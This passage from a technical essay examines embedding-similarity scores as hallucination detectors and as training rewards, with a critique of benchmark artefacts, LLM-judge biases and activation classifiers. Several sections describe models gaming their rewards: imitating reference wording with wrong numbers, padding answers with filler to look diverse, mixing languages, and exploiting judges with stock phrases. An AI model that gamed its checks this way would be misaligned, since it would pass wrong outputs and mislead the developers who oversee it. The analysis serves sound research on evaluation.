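It doesn't explain Marín's result as well. A full sentence that repeats words from the question should be close to it, so the wrong answers should be closer. But in another of Marín's tests on HaluEval, the correct answer was closer to the question by an average of 0.41 under all-MiniLM-L6-v2. The correct and wrong answers had an average cosine of only 0.11 with each other, which is surprisingly low for two answers to the same question. His Semantic Grounding Index also puts the wrong answers nearer to the question than to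 the source.

Such numbers could come from a mistake in matching answers to questions, or perhaps from a difference in how he prepared the texts. HaluEval is public, so another researcher could settle this fairly quickly by embedding the pairs again and reading those with the lowest similarity.

### Checking for clues in length and wording

Before trusting an AUROC, a developer should also compute it with the number of words in each output as the score. If word count does as well as the proximity score, the test hasn't shown that the embeddings contribute anything. A simple classifier given only the outputs can check for other clues in the wording.

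The remedy is to match correct and wrong answers by length. Volodichev and colleagues kept equal numbers of each at every length in HaluEval, which left 1,108 of the 10,000. The AUROC for length then fell from 0.970 to exactly 0.500. None of these studies repeated Marín's or Sinha's cosine test on the matched answers, though that would be the most direct way to resolve their disagreement.

At least one other benchmark has the same problem as HaluEval. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) examines 15,443 pairs of answers about financial filings. The wrong answers average 76.5 words and the correct ones 35.0, even though each pair answers the same question from the same source.

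Length can also be a real sign of error, since a longer answer contains more claims, any of which may be false. *The Illusion of Progress* found that simple measures of length could perform as well as much more complicated detectors on answers that models wrote normally. When length does indicate error, matching lengths would remove useful information. But the developer should still report the word count's AUROC, since counting words takes less compute than computing embeddings.

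A benchmark with unsuitable wrong answers may still have useful questions. *CHORD* (2026) gives models the HaluEval questions and source passages and has them write their own answers. It hides the supplied wrong answers from the models and uses them only to help with grading. The new answers need labels, but their errors are ones the models made themselves.

### False answers written from memory

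Marín also suspected that artificial negatives make detection look too easy, so he collected the 212 false answers that a non-expert wrote from memory. The questions cover nine areas, the largest of which are Python, finance and medicine. Correct answers average 55.6 words and false ones 57.3, so length is almost no help in telling them apart.

He compared them with false answers that a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, generated for the same questions, and with his 500 HaluEval pairs. The table shows how often the correct answer was closer to the question than the false one; guessing would give 50%.

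| Encoder | False answer by a person | False answer by Claude | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 69.3% | 72.6% | 95.4% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 78.3% | 75.9% | 97.2% |
| bge-small-en-v1.5 | 71.7% | 73.1% | 96.6% |
| gte-small | 69.3% | 73.6% | 88.4% |

A developer who tested only on HaluEval would expect 88% to 97% but get 69% to 78% on the human-written answers. The drop is similar for every encoder, so it is unlikely to be specific to one model.

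Marín attributes HaluEval's high figures to traces that a language model leaves when told to write something false. The results for Claude count against this explanation, because Claude was also told to write false answers, and these were about as hard to detect as those written by a person. The high figures more likely come from differences in length and form between HaluEval's correct and wrong answers, perhaps along with whatever made its similarities strangely low.

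Even 69% to 78% may be too optimistic for a deployed detector. Marín's test compares two answers to the same question, which cancels out differences between questions. A deployed system usually scores one answer and compares that score with a fixed cut-off. For an entailment model on the same human-written pairs, the correct answer scored higher in 57.5% of cases, but the AUROC was only 0.536.

All the human-written false answers came from one English speaker, and the result varied widely between subject areas. A person's memory lapses may also differ from a language model's errors. These answers are a much better check than swapped answers, but they can't replace a sample of the model's own mistakes.

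Both studies are single-author preprints with unexplained figures, so neither is strong enough evidence to decide whether to use a proximity score. Both also support a broader conclusion, that good performance on artificial wrong answers is weak evidence of good performance on natural ones. That conclusion is more reliable because Friel and Sanyal, and Volodichev and colleagues, also reached it from different evidence.

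### When few outputs are wrong

A detector with a low false alarm rate can still produce mostly false alarms. Let p be the base rate, the share of all outputs that are wrong, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate. The share of flagged outputs that are actually wrong is

p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

The table covers 10,000 hypothetical outputs and the two detectors from Sinha's comparison, the LLM judge (d = 67%, f = 7%) and the combined score (d = 67%, f = 78%). These rates are assumed to be the same at every base rate.

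| Outputs that are wrong | Flagged by the judge | Of those, wrong | Flagged by the combined score | Of those, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,900 | 1,340 (71%) | 7,580 | 1,340 (18%) |
| 5% | 1,000 | 335 (34%) | 7,745 | 335 (4.3%) |
| 1% | 760 | 67 (9%) | 7,789 | 67 (0.9%) |

When 5% of outputs are wrong, two thirds of the judge's flags are false alarms. This may be acceptable if a person reviews the flagged outputs, since they would find 335 of the 500 errors by reading 1,000 outputs instead of 10,000. The flags would be a poor basis for rejecting outputs automatically, because the system would discard 665 correct ones.

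At this setting, only 4.3% of the outputs that the combined score flags are wrong, compared with 7.3% of those it passes. A reviewer would therefore find errors at a higher rate by reading the outputs it did not flag.

On a benchmark where half the answers are wrong, 91% of the judge's flags would be correct. That share would be much lower in use if the base rate of wrong answers were 5%. Accuracy, the share of all outputs that a detector classifies correctly, also depends on the base rate. Sinha's score had an accuracy of 91.6% on WikiBio, where flagging every biography would have given about 92%.

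## Using the score as a training reward

A detector that misjudges a rare kind of output makes few mistakes, because it only judges what the model already writes. A score used as a training reward needs to be more reliable, because training makes the model produce more of whatever scores highly, including any wrong outputs that score above correct ones.

Suppose 1% of a model's outputs have a fault that raises their score, and the training method compares eight outputs at a time. About 8% of these groups contain a faulty output, and training reinforces the fault each time. Once 10% of outputs are faulty, they appear in 57% of groups. An AUROC measured before training would barely reflect the fault, because only 1% of outputs had it then. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its reward without achieving the reward's purpose.

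### A training group with one wrong number

Most of the experiments below use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several answers to each prompt and compares their rewards. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, define the advantage of an answer as

advantage = (reward − mean reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

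Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and the effect is stronger the further the advantage is from zero. The method also limits the size of each update and penalises drift from the original model.

Suppose the reward is the cosine similarity to a reference answer, and a group of four answers has these made-up similarities:

| Answer | Similarity | Advantage |
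|---|---|---|
| Correct paraphrase | 0.82 | +0.62 |
| Wrong number in the reference's wording | 0.95 | +1.07 |
| Correct but terse | 0.61 | −0.12 |
| Off-topic | 0.20 | −1.57 |

The mean score is 0.645 and the standard deviation is 0.284. Training strongly discourages the off-topic answer, but it reinforces the answer with the wrong number most and slightly discourages one of the two correct answers. A reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones would have given advantages of +1, −1, +1 and −1.

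A model that answers tersely can raise its similarity reward by 0.34, to 0.95, by imitating the reference's wording, even with the wrong number. Correcting the number would then add only 0.05, bringing the score to 1. So the reward does favour the right number when the wording is the same, but the model will probably learn to imitate the wording much faster than it learns the right number.

Changing the scale doesn't solve this. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. Setting low scores to zero changes the advantages but may not help. With a baseline of 0.60, the four advantages become +0.51, +1.39, −0.92 and −0.98, so training discourages the terse correct answer almost as strongly as the off-topic one.

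Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences once the answers become alike. If three answers score 0.94 and a fourth scores 0.95, the fourth has an advantage of +1.73. This is larger than the wrong number's advantage in the table, even though a difference of 0.01 may be noise.

### BERTScore as a reward

Li and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, on about 29,500 prompts that call for long answers. They compared four rewards: BERTScore, ROUGE-L (which measures word overlap), PrefBERT (their own small scorer), and GRM (a 3-billion-parameter reward model that learned from people's preferences and uses no reference). GPT-4 rated the models' answers to new prompts from 1 to 5, and human raters did the same for the larger model's answers.

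| Reward | GPT-4, 1.5B model | GPT-4, 3B model | Human raters, 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 3.21 | 3.59 | 3.21 |
| ROUGE-L | 2.62 | 3.37 | 3.31 |
| BERTScore | 2.47 | 3.49 | 3.23 |
| PrefBERT | 3.74 | 3.98 | 3.36 |
| GRM | 3.79 | 3.99 | 2.55 |

GPT-4 rated both models lower after they were trained on BERTScore. The share of the smaller model's answers it rated 4 or 5 fell from 39% to 6.5%. The human raters saw almost no change in the larger model and didn't rate the smaller one.

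The larger model's BERTScore reward rose by about 0.25 during training, which Li and colleagues call a minimal change. Evaluations by GPT-4 and human raters showed no matching improvement in the answers. The model tended to give generic replies. For example, when asked to sort some AI technologies into categories, it often just defined each one.

Neither set of ratings is very reliable. GPT-4 seems to give long answers higher ratings. It rated the GRM-trained 3B model highest of the trained models, but the human raters disliked that model's answers, which averaged 710 words. The BERTScore-trained model's answers were slightly shorter than the original model's (180 words against 194), which may explain part of its lower rating from GPT-4.

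Four of the paper's authors rated the answers without knowing which model had written each one. The results also contain an error, because PrefBERT's overall rating of 3.36 is lower than its rating on each of the three datasets (3.50, 3.55 and 3.60), which is impossible for an average. The raters were supposed to judge 50 prompts from each dataset, but several of the overall percentages fit a total of 82 prompts, not 150. Averaging the three datasets equally gives 3.27 for the original model, 3.18 for BERTScore and 3.55 for PrefBERT. On these figures, BERTScore training still makes little difference, and PrefBERT's lead is larger.

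### How PrefBERT differs from a similarity

PrefBERT is an encoder with 150 million parameters, but it doesn't compare two embeddings. It joins the reference and the answer into one text, computes a single vector h for the pair, and converts this vector into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Li and colleagues learned the weights w and the constant b, along with the encoder, from about 19,000 pairs of texts with quality ratings from 1 to 5. They rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1, so a score of 0.75 corresponds to a predicted rating of 4.

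Because PrefBERT processes both texts together, it can compare "1972" in the answer with "1927" in the reference. Training on the ratings can also make it penalize a wrong year more than a change of wording. It can give a good paraphrase the highest score, whereas cosine similarity drops with any difference in wording that moves the embedding.

The study doesn't use minimal pairs to test whether PrefBERT learned to catch wrong numbers. The evaluation focused more on qualities such as coherence and conciseness than on correctness. Formatting may also explain some of the improvement. The PrefBERT-trained model used headings, lists or similar formatting in 81% of its answers, compared with 29% for the original model, and the raters often found such answers easier to read.

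### Explanations for a medical entrance exam

Similarity rewards have also produced good results. In *Shaping Explanations*, Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer questions from Italy's medical-school entrance exam and explain its answers. They first trained it on textbooks and worked examples, then ran 1,000 steps of GRPO with six answers per question. The reward included the cosine similarity between the model's explanation and a tutor's, minus its similarity to generic text.

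Three language models compared explanations in pairs without knowing which system had written them. Pappone and colleagues turned the results into Elo ratings, which work as they do in chess:

| Training | Elo |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 1467 |
| Textbooks and worked examples only | 1485 |
| GRPO with a language-model judge | 1481 |
| GRPO with ROUGE-L | 1507 |
| GRPO with similarity and ROUGE-L | 1542 |
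| GRPO with similarity | 1554 |

On the usual Elo scale, the similarity-trained model's 88-point lead over the baseline means it would win about 62% of comparisons. It would win about 57% against the ROUGE-L model and 52% against the model trained on both.

The similarity reward had no such advantage in accuracy. On a set of reasoning questions, the similarity-trained model got 58.1% right, the ROUGE-L and judge-trained models each got 58.0%, and the baseline got 46.5%. Since the three trained models scored nearly the same, most of the improvement probably came from what their training runs had in common.

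In all three runs, the model earned one point for a final answer that exactly matched the correct one, and was also rewarded for using the right format and including a reasoning section. Pappone and colleagues report no run with only these rewards, so the effect of adding similarity is unknown.

Adding the point for a correct answer to the earlier GRPO group changes the advantages to +1.07 for the paraphrase, −0.31 for the wrong number, +0.73 for the terse answer and −1.49 for the off-topic one, so training now discourages the wrong number. But if all six answers in a group reach the right conclusion, they all get the point and their advantages don't change. Similarity then largely determines which explanation training reinforces, and training may barely penalize a false step on the way to a correct answer.

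The language-model judges considered logical soundness as well as clarity, so they may have penalised some false steps. No tutor or student rated the explanations. The results are good evidence that a similarity reward can teach a model to write explanations that other models prefer, provided that something else checks the answer.

### Tibetan translations and headlines

Zhang and colleagues had no direct check of correctness in their Tibetan study, but translation suits a similarity reward better because the output should match its reference in content. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 examples, then used GRPO on about 90,000 more to improve its translations from Tibetan into Chinese. Average similarity to the references rose from 0.56 to 0.72, which alone shows only that the model learned to raise its reward. The rise in BLEU from 0.40 to 0.45 is more convincing because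 BLEU wasn't part of the reward. On a separate task, writing Tibetan headlines, similarity rose from 0.58 to 0.64 and ROUGE-L from 0.22 to 0.25.

Ordinary supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce the references word by word, did better on translation than GRPO training on similarity with the same data. It reached a BLEU of 0.60 and a similarity of 0.83, which was higher than the GRPO model's similarity even though that model was trained to increase it. A language-model judge preferred the supervised model's translations in 59% of comparisons and the GRPO model's in 34%.

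The GRPO model scored 47.0 on a Chinese reading test, compared with 41.8 for the supervised model, so it had apparently lost less of its earlier ability. The judge also preferred its headlines, by 51% to 35%. Imitating one reference may have helped less with headlines because many different headlines can suit the same article.

The reward also had to discourage the model from mixing Tibetan and Chinese, a form of reward hacking that lowers similarity only slightly when the encoder is multilingual. Zhang and colleagues therefore multiplied the rescaled similarity by 1.5 and added one point for outputs that stayed in the correct script. A mixed output could then outscore a clean one only if its rescaled similarity was more than 0.67 higher.

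Without this check, the model often mixed the two languages. When the reward combined BLEU and similarity, removing the check reduced the final similarity from 0.62 to 0.23. The paper doesn't report a run with similarity as the only reward, so it is unclear how badly that would have failed.

The reference translations, the short initial training and the script check all helped keep the training from going wrong, but none of them checks individual details. BLEU rose, so the translations probably improved on average, but they could still contain many individual mistakes.

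### When BERTScore and recovered information diverge

A September 2026 finding gives another reason for caution about using BERTScore as a reward. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reconstruct a short text from an activation, a list of numbers that another language model computes while reading the text. Their model wrote eight reconstructions for each activation, and they then trained it to prefer a high-reward reconstruction to a low-reward one.

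One version used BERTScore against the original text as the reward. Two others gave a language model only the reconstruction and rewarded correct answers to a question about either the text's main point (gist) or a specific detail. The columns show each version's results on all three measures.

| Reward | BERTScore | Gist | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before preference training) | 0.424 | 0.254 | 0.335 |
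| BERTScore | 0.423 | 0.247 | 0.332 |
| Gist questions | 0.348 | 0.363 | 0.422 |
| Detail questions | 0.364 | 0.324 | 0.405 |

Training on BERTScore slightly lowered the amount of information in the reconstructions. BERTScore didn't rise either, so this wasn't reward hacking. The model learned nothing useful from the reward in this setting.

In the other two rows, BERTScore fell while the reconstructions preserved more of the information that the questions covered. A developer choosing among these four models by BERTScore would have picked the original and rejected the two that preserved the most of this information.

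The size of that improvement is less certain, because the same language model provided the question-based rewards and graded the final results. The trained models may have learned to write what it scores highly. The share of highly repetitive reconstructions also rose from 0.8% to 3.1% with the gist reward, which might explain a little of the fall in BERTScore.

### The collapse to identical posts

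The clearest failure comes from Krishnan and Evans, who rewarded new social media posts for their similarity to successful past ones. They used GRPO to train a model with half a billion parameters, which wrote eight posts about each article. The posts were varied for the first 80 steps, then became more alike. After about step 100, all eight posts about an article were identical, giving only its title and a link.

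Krishnan and Evans think the model discovered that identical posts produce a zero gradient (no push to change), and that training treated this as safe. The advantage formula supports only half of this explanation. If all eight posts get the same reward, every advantage is zero, so the rewards no longer change the model. This helps explain why the collapse lasted, since the model had stopped writing anything better for training to reinforce.

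The zero gradient in groups of matching posts doesn't explain how the collapse began. The formula has no bonus for matching, and a zero gradient doesn't push the model towards posts that match. In a mixed group, training reinforces a post only if its reward is above the group's mean. Plain posts must therefore have scored above the mean often enough to become more common, unless the drift towards them was partly chance.

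The penalties are a more likely cause, and Krishnan and Evans also mention them. Suppose a plain headline always earns 0.37. A livelier post earns 0.45 but loses 0.30 to a penalty one time in three, so it averages 0.35. Training will then favour the headline, even though the livelier post usually scores higher.

The rewards that Krishnan and Evans published fit this account. An early group had a mean reward of 0.364 and a standard deviation of 0.072, while a group from just before the collapse had a mean of 0.360 and a standard deviation of 0.013. The posts had become more uniform but no better on average. Two groups are too few to confirm the account. A stronger test would compare the rewards of plain and livelier posts within the same groups between steps 80 and 100.

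### Repetition penalties and their side effects

Krishnan and Evans responded by penalizing posts in the same group whose cosine similarity exceeded 0.9. The posts became more varied, but the model began repeating phrases within a single post, such as a company's name three times in a row. They added penalties for repeated phrases and patterns. As the penalties accumulated, the model started outputting its own training instructions instead of posts.

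Penalties can outweigh the reward they are meant to protect. Krishnan and Evans report that a typical post earned between 0.1 and 0.8, while the combined penalties could reach 0.85. They later cut the penalties by 60% to 75%. The paper gives 0.85 as the maximum both before and after the cut, but elsewhere it gives the earlier maximum as 2.8, which would make 0.85 the reduced figure. A maximum of 0.85 still breaks their rule that penalties should total no more than half of a typical reward.

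Krishnan and Evans also tried a short extra phase of training on prompts that the model found difficult. Their example is an article about DoorDash's plan to buy Deliveroo for $3.9 billion. After ordinary GRPO, the model wrote a vague post about an exciting deal. After 15 steps of the extra training, its post was livelier and more specific, which they count as an improvement. But it also said that DoorDash was getting an offer from Deliveroo, which reverses the buyer and the seller. The original model had made the same mistake. One example doesn't show how common such errors were, but it shows that training can make posts less dull and repetitive without correcting a swapped role.

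The advice to watch the training closely is sound, because a sharp drop in the spread of rewards is an early sign of collapse. A developer who sees one can stop training and return to an earlier version of the model. But monitoring the spread won't detect a model that writes varied posts with wrong facts.

### Filler that makes answers look different

Another way to prevent identical answers is to reward a group for being diverse. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, embed several answers to a prompt and measure the volume that their vectors span. For two answers with cosine similarity c, their diversity term is

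diversity = ln(4 − c²)

This is largest when the embeddings are perpendicular. Here a low similarity raises the reward, but the model can exploit it just as easily.

When Chen and colleagues combined this term with a reward for correct final answers to reasoning problems, the model learned to answer correctly and then add random or irrelevant text. The extra text didn't affect the reward for correctness, but it made the answers' embeddings less similar. For example, if it lowered the cosine similarity of two answers from 0.95 to 0.60, their diversity would rise from 1.13 to 1.29.

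One possible remedy is a cosine filter that rejects answers too far from the question. It should catch irrelevant filler, but text related to the question can get past it. To see why, treat an answer's embedding as the average of two vectors of length 1, one for the solution and one for the filler. Suppose the solution has a cosine of 0.80 with the question:

| Filler | Cosine of filler with question | Cosine of filler with solution | Cosine of whole answer with question |
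|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 0 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Related to the question | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.84 |

A cut-off of 0.70 rejects irrelevant filler but passes related filler, which even brings the answer closer to the question. The model can still make a group of answers look more diverse by adding different related text to each one, such as a remark about the method in one and a similar problem in another.

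Chen and colleagues replaced the check of the final answer with a reward model that scores the whole response. The trained model then solved 76.3% of school mathematics problems on the first attempt, about the same as the 76.8% for training without the diversity term. With ten attempts per problem, it found a correct answer to 91.2%, compared with 87.9% without the term. The diversity was therefore useful once the model could no longer pad its responses without penalty.

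How a developer measures diversity also matters. Chen and colleagues asked a model to recommend a city for a trip and rewarded the average distance between its answers. Two big cities came to dominate the recommendations. When a group's answers are split evenly between two cities, many pairs are far apart, even though the group contains only two different answers. Rewarding the volume spanned by the answers' embeddings instead produced a wider range of cities, because a repeated answer adds no new direction.

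### Credit only for new progress

A model rewarded for similarity to a reference can also increase its reward by repeating the same good step. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) limit this in *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* by giving credit only for new progress. Their method, SCPO, trains agents on multi-step tasks, such as finding and heating an object in a simulated house. An agent attempts each task several times, and the simulation marks each attempt as a success or failure.

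Ordinary training tends to discourage every step of a failed attempt, even if the agent did most of them correctly. SCPO uses the longest successful attempt in the group as a reference and gives partial credit for similar steps in the failed ones. A step gets credit only if its similarity to a reference step exceeds a cut-off and that reference step comes after all the reference steps already matched. The credit is the similarity after the same threshold-and-rescale correction as in the Tibetan study, so a match at or below a chosen baseline gets none.

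Suppose the successful agent found a mug, heated it and put it in a cabinet. Another agent finds the mug, repeats that step twice and heats the mug, but never puts it away. With a baseline of 0.5 and a cut-off of 0.8, the credits might be:

| Step in the failed attempt | Similarity to the matching step | Credit for every match | Credit for new progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the mug | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
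| Find the mug again | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Find the mug again | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Heat the mug | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Total | | 3.50 | 1.70 |

Repeating a step no longer earns anything, however long the attempt lasts. The table processes the steps in the order they happened. Xu and colleagues use a different order because chronological order would give too much credit to the routine movements at the start of nearly every attempt.

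With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, SCPO succeeded in 93.7% of household tasks and 74.8% of online shopping tasks, compared with 86.7% and 65.0% for GiGPO, the method it builds on. Xu and colleagues used the same settings as GiGPO but took its results from the original paper instead of running it again. SCPO's advantage was smaller with a 7-billion-parameter model.

These results are only indirect evidence about embedding similarity. SCPO compares steps with a cross-encoder, which, like PrefBERT, processes both texts together. The reward also still includes the simulation's result, and partial credit can't make a failed attempt count as successful, so training keeps a measure of success that doesn't depend on similarity.

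A developer could apply the same rule to written answers by giving credit for each reference sentence at most once. This would stop a model from raising its score by restating a point. But a sentence that matches the reference except for a wrong year would still get nearly full credit, because the rule only limits how often a match counts.

To check whether a rising score means more correct outputs, the developer can regularly have people mark a random sample of the current model's outputs as correct or wrong during training. If the average similarity rises from 0.80 to 0.90 while the share of correct outputs stays at 70%, the model is probably learning the references' wording but not their facts. Older labelled outputs can't show this, because they come from a model that hadn't yet learned to raise the score.

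## Combining proximity with checks of correctness

People can check only a sample of a model's outputs for correctness, so a developer who wants to catch wrong names and numbers in every output needs an automatic check of content. These checks usually take more computation than comparing embeddings and also make mistakes, so it helps to know where similarity is enough.

### What proximity can do alone

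Contrastive training prepares an encoder well for finding candidate passages. If a developer takes the ten passages closest to a claim, some of them can contradict it without doing harm, because a checker will read them next. Similarity can also catch off-topic output, as long as the cut-off is low.

It is safer to remove duplicate answers after checking their content. A developer with 20 sampled answers can drop any whose cosine with an answer already kept is above 0.97. But in the earlier minimal pairs, the sentences with the years 1927 and 1972 had a cosine of 0.98, so this filter would treat them as duplicates and might keep the wrong one.

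If correctness depends on a single name, number, negation or symbol, similarity can't settle it.

### Exact and executable tests

The most dependable checks are those a program can do without judging meaning, such as comparing a final answer with the correct one after removing formatting differences, or running generated code on inputs whose correct outputs are known.

Programs that check answers usually fail by rejecting correct ones. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) describes a checker that rejected the formula f(x) = 2x, which matched the reference answer, because the model had put a box around it. A more tolerant checker accepted it, but such programs still make mistakes on answers that have several valid forms. The language model o3, used as a judge, accepted more of these forms but also gave credit for incomplete sets of solutions.

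According to *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), rule-based checks reject correct answers more often when the model in training is stronger. Model-based checks are more accurate on a fixed set of answers, but a model in training can learn to produce wrong answers that they accept. The paper recommends using rules wherever they are reliable and combining them with model-based checks elsewhere.

Some factual claims also allow an exact test. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes VeriFin, which searches company filings for the figures behind a financial claim and passes them to a solver, a program that checks logical and arithmetic constraints. VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while other methods accepted between 6 and 92. But a claim can pass such a test and still mislead. "Parliament was sitting in Canberra by 1972" is true, but many readers would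 infer that Parliament had only recently moved there.

### Splitting an answer into claims

A long answer seldom has one exact solution, but a developer can split it into claims and verify each one. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) describes a procedure in which a language model does the splitting:

1. Split each sentence into statements that contain a single proposition.
2. Replace pronouns and incomplete names.
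3. Restore missing times, causes and comparisons.
4. Add any background that the statement takes for granted.
5. Check that someone could verify each claim objectively, and revise it if not.

For example, the answer "Parliament moved from Melbourne to Canberra in 1972, and Walter Burley Griffin designed the city" contains three claims: that Parliament moved from Melbourne to Canberra, that it did so in 1972, and that Griffin designed Canberra. Two are true, so the answer scores 0.67, and the developer can see which claim is wrong. If the splitting model also lists "Parliament moved" as a claim, the score rises to 0.75 although the answer is the same. *MedScore* (2025) warns that redundant claims can raise or lower scores in this way.

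*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) traces how the method developed. FActScore split biographies into atomic facts. SAFE extended this to other subjects, rewrote vague references and removed irrelevant claims, but critics argued that it also removed many claims worth checking. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims.

Splitting responses into claims seems fairly reliable. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims and found one that misstated the original response and 13 that made no sense without context. *VetScore* (2026), which checks answers about veterinary medicine, found splitting problems in 11 of 120 passages. Correcting them changed the average score by only 0.006.

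It is less clear whether splitting improves the final verdict. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) points out that splitting has no natural end, since "California has implemented a plastic bag ban" also implies that California exists. Earlier studies it cites found no consistent benefit from finer claims. However, *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that compound claims left unsplit sometimes passed when the evidence supported only part of them.

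### Entailment models

Once the developer has a claim and a passage, an entailment model can return the probability that the passage supports the claim. Like PrefBERT, it has the advantage of processing both texts together. *DecMetrics* (2025) uses such a probability to check whether the claims split from a statement cover everything in it.

Recent results are weaker than this advantage suggests. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) tested the entailment model MiniCheck on 2,700 human-labelled responses from RAGTruth. Its AUROC was 0.663 over all responses but only 0.490 to 0.605 within each of the three tasks. The overall figure is higher because the tasks have different error rates, so a score can do better than chance just by telling the tasks apart.

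The test may somewhat understate MiniCheck's performance, because Rathmayr and colleagues appear to have given it whole responses, while *VeriFastScore* (2025) describes it as a classifier of single sentences. Checking each sentence separately might give better results, but a developer would need labelled outputs to find out whether it does.

### LLM judges

Unlike an entailment model, an LLM judge can be told to ignore harmless background or to treat a wrong dose as serious. In Sinha's test, a small judge separated right from wrong answers far better than a score based partly on similarity. But this flexibility also lets judges respond to features unrelated to correctness.

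In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judge models pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with headings and lists. Style bias was the share of pairs in which a judge chose the formatted answer minus the share in which it chose plain prose. This bias was 0.10 for GPT-4o and between 0.40 and 0.76 for the other four. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, compared with 73% to 97% for those four judges.

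Preferences about length differed more. Two Gemini models and Llama 3.3 favoured longer answers, GPT-4o was almost neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter ones.

Newer judges have some of the opposite biases. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested two judges from 2024 and five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Swapping the order of two answers changed at most 6% of each newer judge's verdicts beyond chance, compared with 37% and 21% for the older two. But all five newer judges penalised padding, even in the better answer, and emotional language and invented citations still influenced them.

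On one set of questions, these and similar changes reduced the newer judges' accuracy from 94–98% to 77–84%. But both answers in each pair were meant to be correct, and the "better" one was only clearer, so the drop shows how sensitive the judges are to presentation, not how often they accept false statements.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic checks used in training, reports how often some of these checks err. One LLM judge passed 33.6% of wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. A specialised reward model, tested on different data, passed only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Models in training can also exploit a judge's weaknesses. Single symbols or stock opening phrases raised the average share of wrong answers passed to 80.6% with Llama-3-70B as the judge and 14.6% with GPT-4o.

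### Classifiers on a model's activations

A language model's activations can contain information that its written verdict doesn't express. Rathmayr and colleagues use this information as follows:

1. A separate language model reads the source, the question and the response, without writing anything.
2. The program takes one vector per response token from a middle layer and averages these vectors.
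3. It reduces the average to 512 numbers.
4. A simple classifier, trained on 15,090 responses that people had labelled, turns those numbers into the probability that the response contains something unsupported.

A sentence encoder may also average token vectors, but here the model processes the source first, so its vectors for "1972" can reflect that the source has 1927. The human labels then determine which differences affect the score.

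With four different models as readers, the AUROC was between 0.879 and 0.894. When Rathmayr and colleagues asked the same four models directly whether the response contained unsupported claims, the AUROC was between 0.418 and 0.728. They tried only one prompt and didn't tune it, so better prompts might reduce the gap.

These classifiers can also learn shortcuts. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared several earlier activation-based detectors with a rule that flagged every response in RAGTruth's data-to-text task, where errors are most common. The rule had an AUROC of 0.712, while the detectors had between 0.704 and 0.746. Detectors trained or tuned on RAGTruth did little better than guessing on another dataset, SQuAD.

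Rathmayr and colleagues' classifier is more convincing, since its AUROC averaged 0.859 within the three tasks. On HaluEval, which it hadn't trained on, its AUROC was 0.643 to 0.704 for summaries and 0.837 to 0.943 for question answering. Word count alone separates the question-answering responses even better, so the classifier's result there is less impressive than it looks.

### Similarity and activations on the same 5,000 answers

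An April 2026 study compared similarity directly with activation classifiers. Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, had LLaMA-2-7B answer questions about short passages. They then tested these methods on 5,000 held-out answers:

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Highest cosine with a reference answer | 0.411 |
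| Mean cosine with the reference answers | 0.409 |
| Word overlap with a reference answer | 0.422 |
| Simplest activation classifier | 0.744 |
| Best activation classifier | 0.858 |

AUC here is the same measure as AUROC. The gap is large, but the labelling method favours the classifiers. Another language model, Mistral-7B, rather than a person, judged whether the passage fully supported each answer. The classifiers, unlike the similarity scores, were trained on its verdicts for about 10,500 other answers, so they could score higher by learning the judge's mistakes as well as its correct verdicts.

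Similarity had two further disadvantages. Some questions were unanswerable, so there was no reference answer to compare with, and the paper doesn't explain what score answers to those questions received. The reference answers were phrases from the passage, often short, so a full-sentence answer may not be very close to the reference even if the passage supports it.

The AUC of 0.41 may also come from a reversed score. Salehmohamed and colleagues labeled hallucinated answers as 1, but they don't say whether they counted high similarity as evidence for or against that label. If they used the raw cosine as the score for hallucination, an AUC below 0.5 means that hallucinated answers tended to be less similar to the references, as one would hope, and the corrected AUC would be about 0.59.

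The paper's reported accuracy of 0.515 and F1 of 0.427 for the highest cosine also support this reading. Both can be true only if the cut-off did at least slightly better than guessing, whatever share of the answers were hallucinated. A gap between 0.59 and 0.86 would still favour the classifiers, but it wouldn't show that similarity was misleading.

### Averaging two checks

Different checks make different mistakes, so combining them can help. Alansari and Luqman recommend this in their survey, but their examples pair trained classifiers with uncertainty measures or with searches for evidence, not with embeddings.

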